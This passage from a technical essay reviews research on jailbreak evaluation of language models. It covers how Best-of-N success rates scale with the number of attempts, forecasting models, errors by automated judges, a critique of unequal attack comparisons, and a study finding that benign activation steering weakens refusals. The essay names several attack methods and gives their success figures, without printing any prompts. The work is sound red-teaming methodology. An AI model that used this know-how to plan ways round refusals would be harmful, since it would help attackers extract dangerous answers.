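With Beta(0.1, 9.9), an attacker needs 10,000 attempts to reach the success rate that 100 attempts reach with Beta(1, 99). An evaluation that takes one reply per request would give all three models the same score.

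The distribution of p also determines how much a loss of refusal robustness helps the attacker. Suppose a change triples every p, raising ASR@1 from 1% to 3% in each case. ASR@100 rises from 63% to 95% if all requests are alike, from 50% to 75% with Beta(1, 99), and from 22% to about 29% with Beta(0.1, 9.9). Under the power law, multiplying every p by c multiplies the unbroken share by c^(−α). Tripling p therefore breaks two thirds of the otherwise unbroken requests when α is 1, but only a tenth of them when α is 0.1, because p is still far too small for the attacker to break most of the others within the budget.

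### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Running 10,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so testers would like to predict the result from a few hundred. Estimating each request's p as its share of successes and putting that into 1 − (1 − p)^N is inaccurate for the requests that matter most, those with a small p. A request with a p of 0.5% has about a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. The estimate of p is then zero, which predicts that the request will never succeed, even though 1,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success.

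SABER fits α and β to the success counts of all the requests at once, so a request with no successes counts as evidence of a low p and not as proof of a p of zero. The version that worked best starts from the ASR measured after n attempts and extends it along the power law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if ASR@100 is 75% and the fitted α is 0.37, the unbroken share at 1,000 attempts should be 25% × (100/1,000)^0.37, or about 11%, which gives an ASR@1,000 of 89%.

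Feng and colleagues tested this on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each of the 12 combinations, so they could compare predictions with measured success rates. SABER's predictions of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The abstract and results table give these figures, but the introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25. The improvement is large on either figure, although several of the true values were close to 100%, where any sensible curve would predict well.

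The Beta distribution fitted less consistently, passing the paper's statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests had a p near 0 or 1. The distribution also doesn't allow for requests that a given attack can never break, which some filters might create. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of the requests has a p of exactly zero, so the ASR levels off at 1 − π. A hundred attempts would often be too few to tell those requests from difficult ones.

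The fitted values explain why one attack can be stronger on the first attempt and another stronger at larger budgets. One of the three attacks, ADV-LLM, uses a model trained to write adversarial text. Against GPT-4.1 mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, it had a higher ASR@1 than random text changes, but the random changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 93% for the random changes and 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes. ADV-LLM broke some requests almost at once and made little progress on the rest, while the random changes had a modest chance of success on a larger share of requests. Choosing between the two by ASR@1 would therefore give the weaker attack for any budget above 15 attempts.

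SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen ASR. Using 200 attempts per request, it predicted that three combinations would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. A developer might find this estimate easier to use than an ASR, because they can compare it with the number of queries a service would allow before acting on an account.

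Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar approach, which fits a distribution to the p values and derives the power law from it. For requests with no observed success, their method uses only the number of such requests and relies on the fitted distribution for the rest. On artificial data with a known exponent, its error was about ten times smaller than that of a straight line fitted to the averaged curve. The straight-line fit would have needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much sampling to be as accurate.

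### A power law, an exponential or neither

Forecasts over longer ranges depend on the shape of the curve, and researchers disagree about it. Hughes and colleagues fitted

−ln(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

across models and types of input. When the ASR is close to 100%, −ln(ASR) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR, so this is the same law that Feng and colleagues later derived from the Beta distribution. Fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text, it predicted the ASR after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points.

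Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the power law can give way to something faster. Their general formula for large N is

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

where C, ν and μ are constants. Everything turns on whether the safest requests have a p that approaches zero. If it does, μ is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually takes over.

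Halder and colleagues tested this by attaching fixed adversarial strings to requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, and sampling many replies from open models. The curves for models such as Llama 3 8B looked like power laws without a string but fell much faster with one, and longer strings generally increased both ν and μ. A stronger commercial model followed the power law even under attack. They also derive both regimes from a mathematical analogy with spin glasses, a type of disordered magnetic material, but the formula above doesn't depend on it. Their measurements couldn't resolve unbroken shares below about one in a thousand, where the competing laws differ most.

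Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects both descriptions, arguing that there is no fixed exponent and that the exponential is a side effect of using a small benchmark. Biroli gives every request a barrier, E = −ln p, so a request with p = 1% has a barrier of 4.6 and one with p = 0.1% has a barrier of 6.9. The barriers are normally distributed across requests, with mean μ_E and standard deviation σ_E. Very high barriers are rarer in this distribution than in the Beta model, so the unbroken share falls slowly at first and then faster and faster. On a plot with logarithmic scales, Biroli's curve keeps bending downwards instead of following the straight line of a power law.

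To test this, Biroli fitted the model to 100 random versions of each of 400 AdvBench requests and compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000. For two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the predicted share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and showed no sign of settling.

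On this argument, the exponential arises because a benchmark has a finite number of requests, one of which is the hardest. Once the attack has very probably broken all the others, the unbroken share is due to that request alone, and the chance that a single request stays unbroken always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the exponential set in later as the subsets grew, as expected if this explanation is right. Halder and colleagues' condition for an exponential, a minimum chance of a harmful answer, also holds in any finite benchmark where every request can be broken. Llama 3 8B, the exception that Schaeffer and colleagues explained, fits the same pattern. But Biroli tested only two kinds of random variation, not fixed adversarial strings, which could create a true minimum by weakening refusals on every request.

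Biroli's experiments also have serious limits. They used five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the random variation was noise added to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a black-box attacker cannot do, although a check using changes to the text supported the same structure. The main judge was also poor. When people reviewed a sample of the replies it had flagged from the smaller Qwen model, only 14% were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. Biroli repeated the forecasts with HarmBench's labels and again with labels that required both judges to agree, and the model still predicted the 10,000-attempt results better than the Beta model.

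Older results give some independent support for an exponent that rises with N. The power-law forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASRs, and the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly downwards. SABER's remaining errors also tended to be underestimates. A power law fitted to small budgets would produce these errors if the true exponent kept growing. When a forecast extends the budget tenfold, the errors are a few points and the choice of law matters little, but at a hundredfold the power law probably makes a model look safer than it is.

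The trade between p and the budget is the same under each of the laws, because it comes from the formula for a single request; the laws differ only in how many more requests the extra attempts will break. In Biroli's model, the unbroken share depends on N and the mean barrier μ_E only through the product N × e^(−μ_E). If the spread σ_E stays fixed, lowering the mean barrier by d has the same effect as multiplying the budget by e^d. A drop of 0.1 is equivalent to about 11% more attempts, a drop of 1.1 to three times as many, and a drop of 2.3 to ten times as many.

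A change to a model could also alter the spread of barriers across requests. For the same mean barrier, a wider spread means more requests that are easy to break with a small budget and more that are very hard to break even with a large one. A change that lowered only the highest barriers would have almost no effect on ASR@1 but could still raise the success rate substantially after thousands of attempts.

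Biroli's model excludes iterative attacks such as PAIR because it requires each attempt to be an independent draw from the same distribution. The rule that a drop of d is equivalent to multiplying the budget by e^d therefore has no established counterpart for PAIR or TAP.

### Forecasting the rarest failures

Best-of-N tests measure how many requests in a fixed set eventually get past a model's refusals. But a company with millions of users needs to know whether any of the queries it receives will produce a particular harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this from tests with far fewer queries than a deployed model would receive.

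Each test query has some probability of producing the harmful answer, even if no sampled reply has contained it yet. Small probabilities add up over many different queries much as they do over repeated attempts, but a few unusually effective queries often account for most of the risk. Forecasting the risk therefore means using these probabilities to predict how effective the most effective query will be in a much larger collection.

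Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score increases. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it, so they can use a test of 1,000 queries to estimate the probability that only one query in 100,000 would exceed.

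The misuse experiments used 100,000 model-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Forecasts for the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than only the highest. Overestimates are preferable here because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that is less safe than it seems.

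A tenfold error is still large, because by the earlier arithmetic it can move the chance of success by as much as 70 percentage points when p is small. The forecasts also rest on only ten queries, so a different test set can change them noticeably. In most of the experiments, the probability of a specific harmful answer was calculated directly from the model's token probabilities, which is efficient for a developer but often impossible for outsiders.

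The method also assumes that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. Someone who revises a prompt after each refusal soon moves away from the kind of query the developer tested. The ten highest scores in the original test set may be a poor guide to how well that person's best prompt will work.

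## Generation Exploitation against GCG: when two success rates can be compared

An attack's success rate rises with the number of attempts, so one attack can score higher than another only because testers tried it more times. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which testers tried one attack 392 times on each request and the other once.

Huang and colleagues proposed Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies only the settings that control how the software draws tokens, namely temperature, top-k and top-p. Top-k allows only the k most likely tokens, and top-p allows only the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) instead adds a string of tokens to the request and uses the target model's weights to adjust that string step by step until the model is likely to begin its reply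 by agreeing. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

For GCG, they ran 500 steps of adjustment on each request, then sampled and judged one reply to the final version. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and judged only the reply that a scoring model picked as most promising. The resulting success rate is close to the share of requests for which any of the 392 replies succeeded, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that the rate rose only modestly when the judge assessed every reply. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore roughly an ASR@392, while GCG's 31% is an ASR@1. If each reply to a request had only a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time.

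Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging the replies to 392 of the 500 versions that GCG produces as it runs, but they don't report trying this. Results from Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, suggest how much judging more replies might have raised GCG's success rate. When they sampled 50 replies instead of one, the rate rose from 32% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 25% to 73% on Google's Gemma 3 1B. The extra replies add little computation, because each takes less than 0.01% of the computation GCG uses.

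With one reply each, GCG might even outperform Generation Exploitation. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment on the same model, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings, compared with the 31% that Huang and colleagues reported for GCG. These figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show that GCG is better, only that the original comparison left the question open.

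The same attack's success rate can also vary widely between papers. Chao and colleagues reported only 2% for GCG against a Llama 2 model, using different requests and a different judge.

### Repeated sampling as a baseline

Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to know whether the settings themselves mattered or only gave the attacker more attempts. They drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting, and added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0. On the 13B model, the single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature.

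The average stayed flat because a higher temperature lowered p for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for others. Suppose p is 40% for one request and zero for another. If a new setting changes these to 30% and 10%, the average is still 20%, but the expected ASR after 49 attempts rises from 50% to nearly 100%. On the smaller 7B model, the single-attempt ASR rose more clearly with temperature, so the setting had some effect there even without repeated attempts.

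Chouldechova and colleagues then looked at an evaluation by Chu and colleagues of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each jailbreak had about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline of unmodified requests had only one. With 50 attempts per request at temperature 2.0, unmodified requests reached an ASR of 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat. In the original evaluation, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model and most of the others less than 60%, although the judges were not identical.

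The 83% overstates how often the model gave harmful answers, because many of the 160 requests were not really harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and would clearly not break it in two. The temperature is also a problem because Beyer and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B quickly became incoherent at temperatures well above 1.

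Beyer and colleagues provide a cleaner baseline by repeating 100 HarmBench requests without rewriting them. At temperature 1, the ASR against Llama 3.1 8B was 12% after one attempt, 31% after ten, 56% after 100 and 71% after 1,000. Against a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called Circuit Breakers, the ASR rose only from 1% to 13% over the same range. A new attack that uses many attempts should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts, which is hard to do on an ordinary model.

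### Comparable quantities and valid measurement

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. One, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment. A larger trial would measure both numbers more precisely, but the comparison would still be meaningless. Comparing an ASR@392 with an ASR@1 has the same problem.

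Two rates can fail this condition even if they have the same name and the same number of attempts. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several jailbreaks succeeds, and others use it for the success rate of the best jailbreak across all requests. If ten jailbreaks each succeed on a different tenth of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

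The other condition is measurement validity, which means that the reported rate must be a good estimate of what it stands for. This requires that the requests be harmful and that the judge correctly identify harmful answers. Using the same procedure for every model doesn't guarantee validity, because its errors may differ between models.

In the earlier example of two equally safe systems with reported rates of 46% and 60%, the figures imply that the judge recognised 76% of real successes and wrongly passed 16% of failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Rearranging the earlier formula for judge errors recovers the true rate α:

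α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for one system and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for the other, both 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out this correction with a confidence interval. It requires a human-labelled sample of replies from each system. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reports a corrected rate of this kind next to the raw one.

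Judges can make more errors on one system than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

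In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) checked four judges against human labels on 596 replies. HarmBench's classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). Together with its overall accuracy, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. The other three judges were small general-purpose models given an untuned prompt, and they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies.

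Gao suggests multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision. But precision depends on how common harmful replies are, and in Gao's sample they made up about 45%. If only 1% of replies were harmful and the judge's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 6%. Testers who borrow a precision figure from another dataset can therefore be badly wrong, especially about a model that rarely gives harmful answers.

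### How judge errors build up during a search

The judge's false positives can hide a real loss of refusal robustness as well as exaggerate an attack's success. Consider again a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failures, independently each time, which produces an apparent ASR@100 of 63% even when no attempt succeeds. If a change triples p from 0.1% to 0.3% on every request, the true ASR@100 rises by 16 points. The reported figure rises by only six points, from about 67% to 73%, even if the judge never misses a real success.

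Real judges don't make their mistakes independently. If HarmBench's classifier wrongly marked a random 16% of harmless replies as harmful, almost every model would reach an ASR of 99% within 30 attempts. Yet in tests by Feng and colleagues that used this classifier as the judge, one attack on GPT-4.1 mini still had an ASR of 75% after 1,000 attempts. The false positives must be concentrated in certain kinds of reply, and flat refusals presumably cause few of them.

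In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The human labellers agreed with the judge in only about 22% of cases. This figure is based on the paper's counts, because its text swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. They argue that an attack which samples thousands of replies also picks up replies that the judge wrongly flags as harmful.

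The "coin flip" in the title refers to four other judges' accuracy on these flagged replies, after Schwinn and colleagues balanced the numbers of harmful and harmless ones. It doesn't apply to ordinary refusals, which are much easier to classify. The finding also doesn't undermine the original Best-of-N results, because Hughes and colleagues had people check every flagged reply.

Multiplying the ASR by the precision is also too harsh when a request has several flagged replies, since only one of them needs to be harmful. If each flagged reply has a chance π of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k is harmful is

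1 − (1 − π)^k.

If the judge's precision π is 54%, one flagged reply gives a 54% chance of a real success, and three flagged replies give a 90% chance. Beyer and colleagues applied this correction after people had checked 400 flagged replies. They found a precision of 59% for single greedy replies and 54% for requests on which the judge had flagged only one of many samples. The correction lowered GCG's ASR@50 on Gemma 3 1B only from 73% to 70%, because most of the broken requests had several flagged replies.

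That correction is probably too mild, because the paper's corrected single-attempt rates correspond to a precision of nearly 80%, whereas its text gives 59%. The formula also assumes independent errors. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applies the same formula but cautions that errors may be correlated and that precision may vary between requests. For example, if a judge misunderstands a topic, three flagged replies about it may all be harmless. Adding more judges may not help much, because Schwinn and colleagues found that when the other judges were all wrong about a reply, the remaining one usually was too.

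In an adaptive search, the judge's mistakes also affect which prompts the attacker model writes next. *ATTCK-R* (2026) describes an attack in which the judge's feedback guides the attacker's planning after every turn. On 279 labelled replies, its judge wrongly flagged 9.6% of the harmless ones and missed 14.8% of the harmful ones. Correcting the final percentage for these errors cannot recover the prompts that the search would have tried with better feedback. A false positive also ends the search, so a real success that would have come later goes unrecorded. A tester can limit the damage by having people check each apparent success and resuming the search if it is false.

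### Testing a change to a model

The same two conditions suggest how a developer could test whether a change has weakened a model and whether search makes the loss worse. The developer would test both the original and the changed model with direct requests and with a search, which gives four success rates. The requests, attacker model, search algorithm, query budget and judge should stay the same throughout, and so should the sampling settings and maximum reply length, unless they are the change being tested. The developer should also check the judge on replies from both models, because a change that makes a model's answers longer or more hedged could alter the judge's error rates.

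The search has to start from scratch on each model. Reusing the prompts that broke the original model takes fewer queries, but it can understate the loss of robustness. Suppose the first search broke 240 of 400 requests and the tester saved the successful prompts. The other 160 requests have no saved prompts, so the ASR on replay cannot exceed 60%, however weak the changed model is. The saved prompts also reflect the original model's replies, whereas a new search could exploit weaknesses that only the changed model has.

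Chance adds to the problem. The Best-of-N experiments showed that a prompt that has worked once often fails on the same model the next time, so replaying saved prompts on the changed model could give a lower ASR than the original search did, even if the change had weakened the model. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the tester would be comparing a direct attack, built on the target itself, with a transfer attack, built on a different model. Sending the saved prompts to both models is still a useful quick check, but it measures resistance to a static attack.

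Here are invented results for a test with 400 requests:

| | Direct requests, one attempt | Search, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% (4 requests) | 60% (240 requests) |
| Changed model | 4% (16 requests) | 80% (320 requests) |

The change clearly weakened the model. Whether search amplified the loss depends on how the developer measures it.

### Four measures of amplification

The simplest measure is the rise in ASR, in percentage points. Another is the odds ratio, where the odds are broken requests divided by unbroken ones. A third is the percentage fall in unbroken requests. A fourth, the equivalent budget, is how many times more attempts an attacker would need against the original model to match the changed model's ASR.

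The equivalent budget requires more information than the table contains. Suppose the original model reaches 4% when the tester sends each direct request four times, and 80% when the search has 400 attempts instead of 100. The four measures then give these results:

| Measure | Direct requests | Search | Effect of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in ASR | 3 points | 20 points | larger loss |
| Odds ratio | 4.1 | 2.7 | smaller loss |
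| Fall in surviving requests | 3% | 50% | larger loss |
| Equivalent budget | 4 times | 4 times | no difference |

All four are correct descriptions of the same data. The rise in ASR measures the practical effect, which is that the attacker gets harmful answers to 80 more requests with search and only 12 more without it. But the arithmetic of repeated attempts can produce a rise like this on its own, as the Best-of-N calculations showed, and it can also produce the fall in surviving requests. Neither change shows that search exploits the changed model in some special way.

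The equivalent budget is better suited to that question. If a change multiplies every small p by four, it has about the same effect as making four times as many attempts, whatever the budget. An equivalent budget of four with direct requests and 20 with search would suggest that search revealed an effect of the change that direct requests missed. For example, the change might have weakened refusals mainly for reworded requests, or the changed model might give partial answers that help the attacker model revise its prompts.

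An odds ratio is less suitable because it can shift with the number of attempts even when the change affects every attempt equally. For a request whose p triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, the odds ratio is 3 after one attempt and about 11 after 1,000. In the invented example, the odds ratio falls as attempts increase, because requests differ in difficulty and many of the remaining ones are hard to break. A developer should choose a measure before running the test, because choosing afterward makes it easy to pick one that supports the preferred conclusion.

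All four measures become unreliable near 0% or 100%. Suppose the search had broken 97% of requests on the original model and 99.5% on the changed one. The rise of 2.5 points would be smaller than the three points for direct requests, so search would appear to have reduced the loss. Surviving requests would have fallen by 83%, from 12 to 2, but that figure depends on ten requests. If both models reach 100%, the final ASR contains no information about the change, and the tester has to compare the models at a smaller budget or use harder requests.

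When harmful answers are rare, direct requests may produce none from the original model and one from the changed model. The odds ratio is then infinite, even though the models differ by only one reply. Sampling each direct request many times gives a better estimate and takes far less computation than the search.

### Curves, first successes and intervals

Many of these difficulties come from reducing a search to one number. The models' full ASR@N curves show the gain at every budget, including those below the ceiling, and whether their ranking changes with the budget. In the GCG tests by Beyer and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one reply per request but less safe with 50.

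The tester can plot ASR against query budget by recording how many queries each request takes to reach its first confirmed success. Requests on which the attack never succeeds must stay in the data, marked as unbroken at the full budget. If the tester averages only the successes, the average may rise for a weaker model, because the attack also succeeds on some harder requests that take more queries. The median over all requests avoids this problem. It is the budget at which the ASR reaches 50%, so it is defined only if the search reaches that rate.

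When an attack's attempts are independent, a tester can continue past the first success and estimate p for each prompt or request. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) sent each of 384 generated attacks 50 times to an application built on GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while a smaller group succeeded fairly often. Trying each attack only once would have given about the same average success rate but hidden this split.

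Confidence intervals should take account of the fact that both models face the same requests. Suppose that in the invented search, 100 requests broke only on the changed model and 20 broke only on the original. (Some of the 20 are to be expected, because a search can fail by chance.) With n requests, b broken only on the changed model and c only on the original, the rise in ASR is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

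√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

This gives a rise of 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 25. Treating the two models' results as independent would give a wider interval, from 14 to 26. For the direct requests, if 14 succeeded only on the changed model and 2 only on the original, the rise is 3 points, with an interval from about 1 to 5.

To calculate an interval for the 17-point difference between the two rises, the tester needs all four results for each request. The tester can draw 400 requests at random from the set, with replacement, keep each request's four results together, and recalculate the difference. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the difference depends on which requests happened to be in the benchmark. ScopeBench uses a similar method, called a clustered bootstrap, for its intervals. The same procedure gives an interval for the equivalent budget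 if the search on the original model ran long enough to reach the changed model's ASR.

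## Benign steering of three open models

Xiong and colleagues came close to running the four-way test just described. They tried direct requests and search on three open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B-it, before and after applying activation steering meant to make the models more useful. Activation steering alters a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining. They concluded that steering learned from harmless data weakens refusals and acts as a "force multiplier" for existing jailbreak pipelines.

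The figures below come from the February 2026 version of the study. For ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Xiong and colleagues added vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning. They also softened the abstract, changing the claim that steering "systematically erodes" the safety margin to "can erode." The abstract's headline figure, an ASR of over 80%, did not change.

### How steering works

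For every token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers. These numbers, called activations, determine which token is likely to come next. Steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at chosen layers:

h̃ = h + αv.

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. To find v, a developer records activations in two situations that differ in the behaviour of interest and works out the direction in which the activations differ.

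Xiong and colleagues built their compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset. They paired each instruction with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, extracted the direction that separated the two, and used it to push the models towards helpful answers. A developer might want this because safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests.

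The second vector makes a model reply in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The procedure for computing and applying it does not involve refusals. Xiong and colleagues compared 400 instructions with and without a request for JSON and averaged the difference in activations. At each token, the software adds just enough of the vector to bring the activation along that direction to the average level for instructions that ask for JSON.

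The developer applies the vector to every conversation. The attacker can't see it, change it or switch it off, and can only send prompts and read replies. Much of the earlier work on steering and safety assumed that the attacker controlled the vector, a setting where a loss of safety is unsurprising.

Both vectors had the intended effect. Compliance steering reduced refusals of 100 harmless prompts from 18 to 1 on Gemma, from 9 to 6 on Llama-2 and from 2 to 0 on Llama-3. JSON steering raised the share of replies in valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

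### Results for direct requests and search

Xiong and colleagues first sent each model the 400 HarmBench requests unchanged. They then attacked the same models with CoP, a search algorithm that three of the researchers had published the year before. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge the replies.

| Model | Vector | ASR, direct requests | Rise in points | ASR, CoP | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
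| Llama-2-7B | Compliance | 0% to 16% | 16 | 77% to 94.25% | 17.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | JSON | 0% to 11.5% | 11.5 | 77% to 88.75% | 11.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | Compliance | 2% to 38.5% | 36.5 | 71% to 81.25% | 10.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | JSON | 2% to 20% | 18 | 71% to 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Compliance | 3.25% to 25.5% | 22.25 | 71% to 93.5% | 22.5 |
| Gemma-7B | JSON | 3.25% to 15.5% | 12.25 | 71% to 90.25% | 19.25 |

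(The paper's text rounds Llama-2's 94.25% up to 95%.)

They also ran PAIR and TAP, but only on Llama-2 with 50 requests. PAIR's success rate rose from 10% to 20% with compliance steering and to 14% with JSON steering. TAP's rose from 20% to 34% with compliance steering and to 26% with JSON steering.

All of these rates rose. With 400 requests, the increases under CoP are too large to be explained by the choice of requests. Even the smallest, 8.5 points, has a 95% interval of about 3 to 14 points if the two runs are treated as independent. The evidence from PAIR and TAP is much weaker. With compliance steering, PAIR succeeded on five more requests and TAP on seven more, with intervals of −4 to 24 points and −3 to 31 points under the same assumption. The JSON vector's gains of two and three requests are weaker evidence still.

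The paper also claims in its introduction and conclusion that steering raised success rates to as much as 99%, but the highest figure in its tables is 94.25%, for Llama-2.

### Does search magnify the loss?

In percentage points, steering mostly doesn't raise the success rate of CoP more than that of direct requests. In three of the table's six rows, the two increases are within 1.25 points of each other. The increase under CoP is clearly larger only for Gemma with the JSON vector, and it is much smaller for Llama-3 with both vectors. PAIR and TAP show a similar pattern on Llama-2, where compliance steering raised their success rates by 10 and 14 points, compared with 16 for direct requests.

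But the test on Llama-3 could not have shown a larger rise under search than for direct requests. CoP already jailbroke the original model on 71% of the requests, so the rate under search could rise by at most 29 points, while compliance steering had raised the direct rate by 36.5 points. A weaker search, or the same search stopped earlier, would have left more room for an increase.

The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and it also shows no magnification. For compliance steering on Llama-3, it is about 31 for direct requests and 1.8 under CoP. On Gemma, it is about 10 for direct requests and 5.9 under CoP. On Llama-2, it is infinite for direct requests because the original model answered none of them. It is 4.9 under CoP (5.7 using the rounded 95%), 2.3 under PAIR and 2.1 under TAP. However, an odds ratio can shrink with more attempts simply because the remaining requests are hard, as in the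 invented example in the previous section.

The requests that CoP failed to break on the original models give the claim more support. On the original Llama-2, CoP left 92 of the 400 requests unbroken. If an attacker then sent each of those once, in plain words, to the compliance-steered model and 16% succeeded, the total success rate would be about 81%. CoP on the steered model reached 94.25%. The same calculation gives 78% for Gemma, where CoP on the steered model reached 93.5%, and 82% for Llama-3, where it reached 81.25%. So on two of the three models, steering helped the search by more than one extra direct attempt would have.

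That is what one would expect if steering raises the chance of success on every attempt in a search, even if the search doesn't exploit steering in any special way. Testing whether it does would require comparing equivalent budgets, but Xiong and colleagues report only final success rates, not the number of queries used. If all requests were equally hard and all attempts independent, the rise on Llama-2 from 77% to 94.25% would be worth about twice as many attempts. It would be worth about 42 times as many if the share of requests still unbroken followed a power law with an exponent of 0.37, the value that Feng and colleagues fitted to random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini.

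I think the main results show that the loss persists under search and, on Llama-2 and Gemma, compounds with it. They don't show that search magnifies the loss beyond what repeated attempts alone would produce.

### Were the losses modest?

The measured losses are larger than the "modest reduction in refusal robustness" that is claimed to greatly help existing pipelines. Steering raised the share of openly harmful requests that Llama-3 answered from 2% to 38.5% (154 of 400), and any developer who ran HarmBench once would have noticed. Even in the case with the smallest loss on direct requests, Llama-2 with the JSON vector, the model went from 0 harmful answers to 46.

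The better evidence is in an appendix. Xiong and colleagues applied compliance steering to two more models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Llama-3-8B hardened with the Circuit Breakers defence, and tested them on 50 requests.

| Model | ASR, direct requests | ASR, CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% to 2% | 52% to 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% to 6% | 62% to 84% |

With direct requests, steering led to one harmful answer from the first model and three from the second. A developer could easily overlook losses of that size. As the claim predicts, the losses were larger under CoP, where the attacker succeeded on nine more requests with the first model and eleven more with the second.

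However, the samples are small. On both models, the rise under CoP is 16 points larger than the direct rise, but the 95% interval for each difference just includes zero if the runs are treated as independent. Finding the same difference on two models is stronger evidence than finding it on one, but the result needs repeating on the full 400 requests.

### Doubts about the measurements

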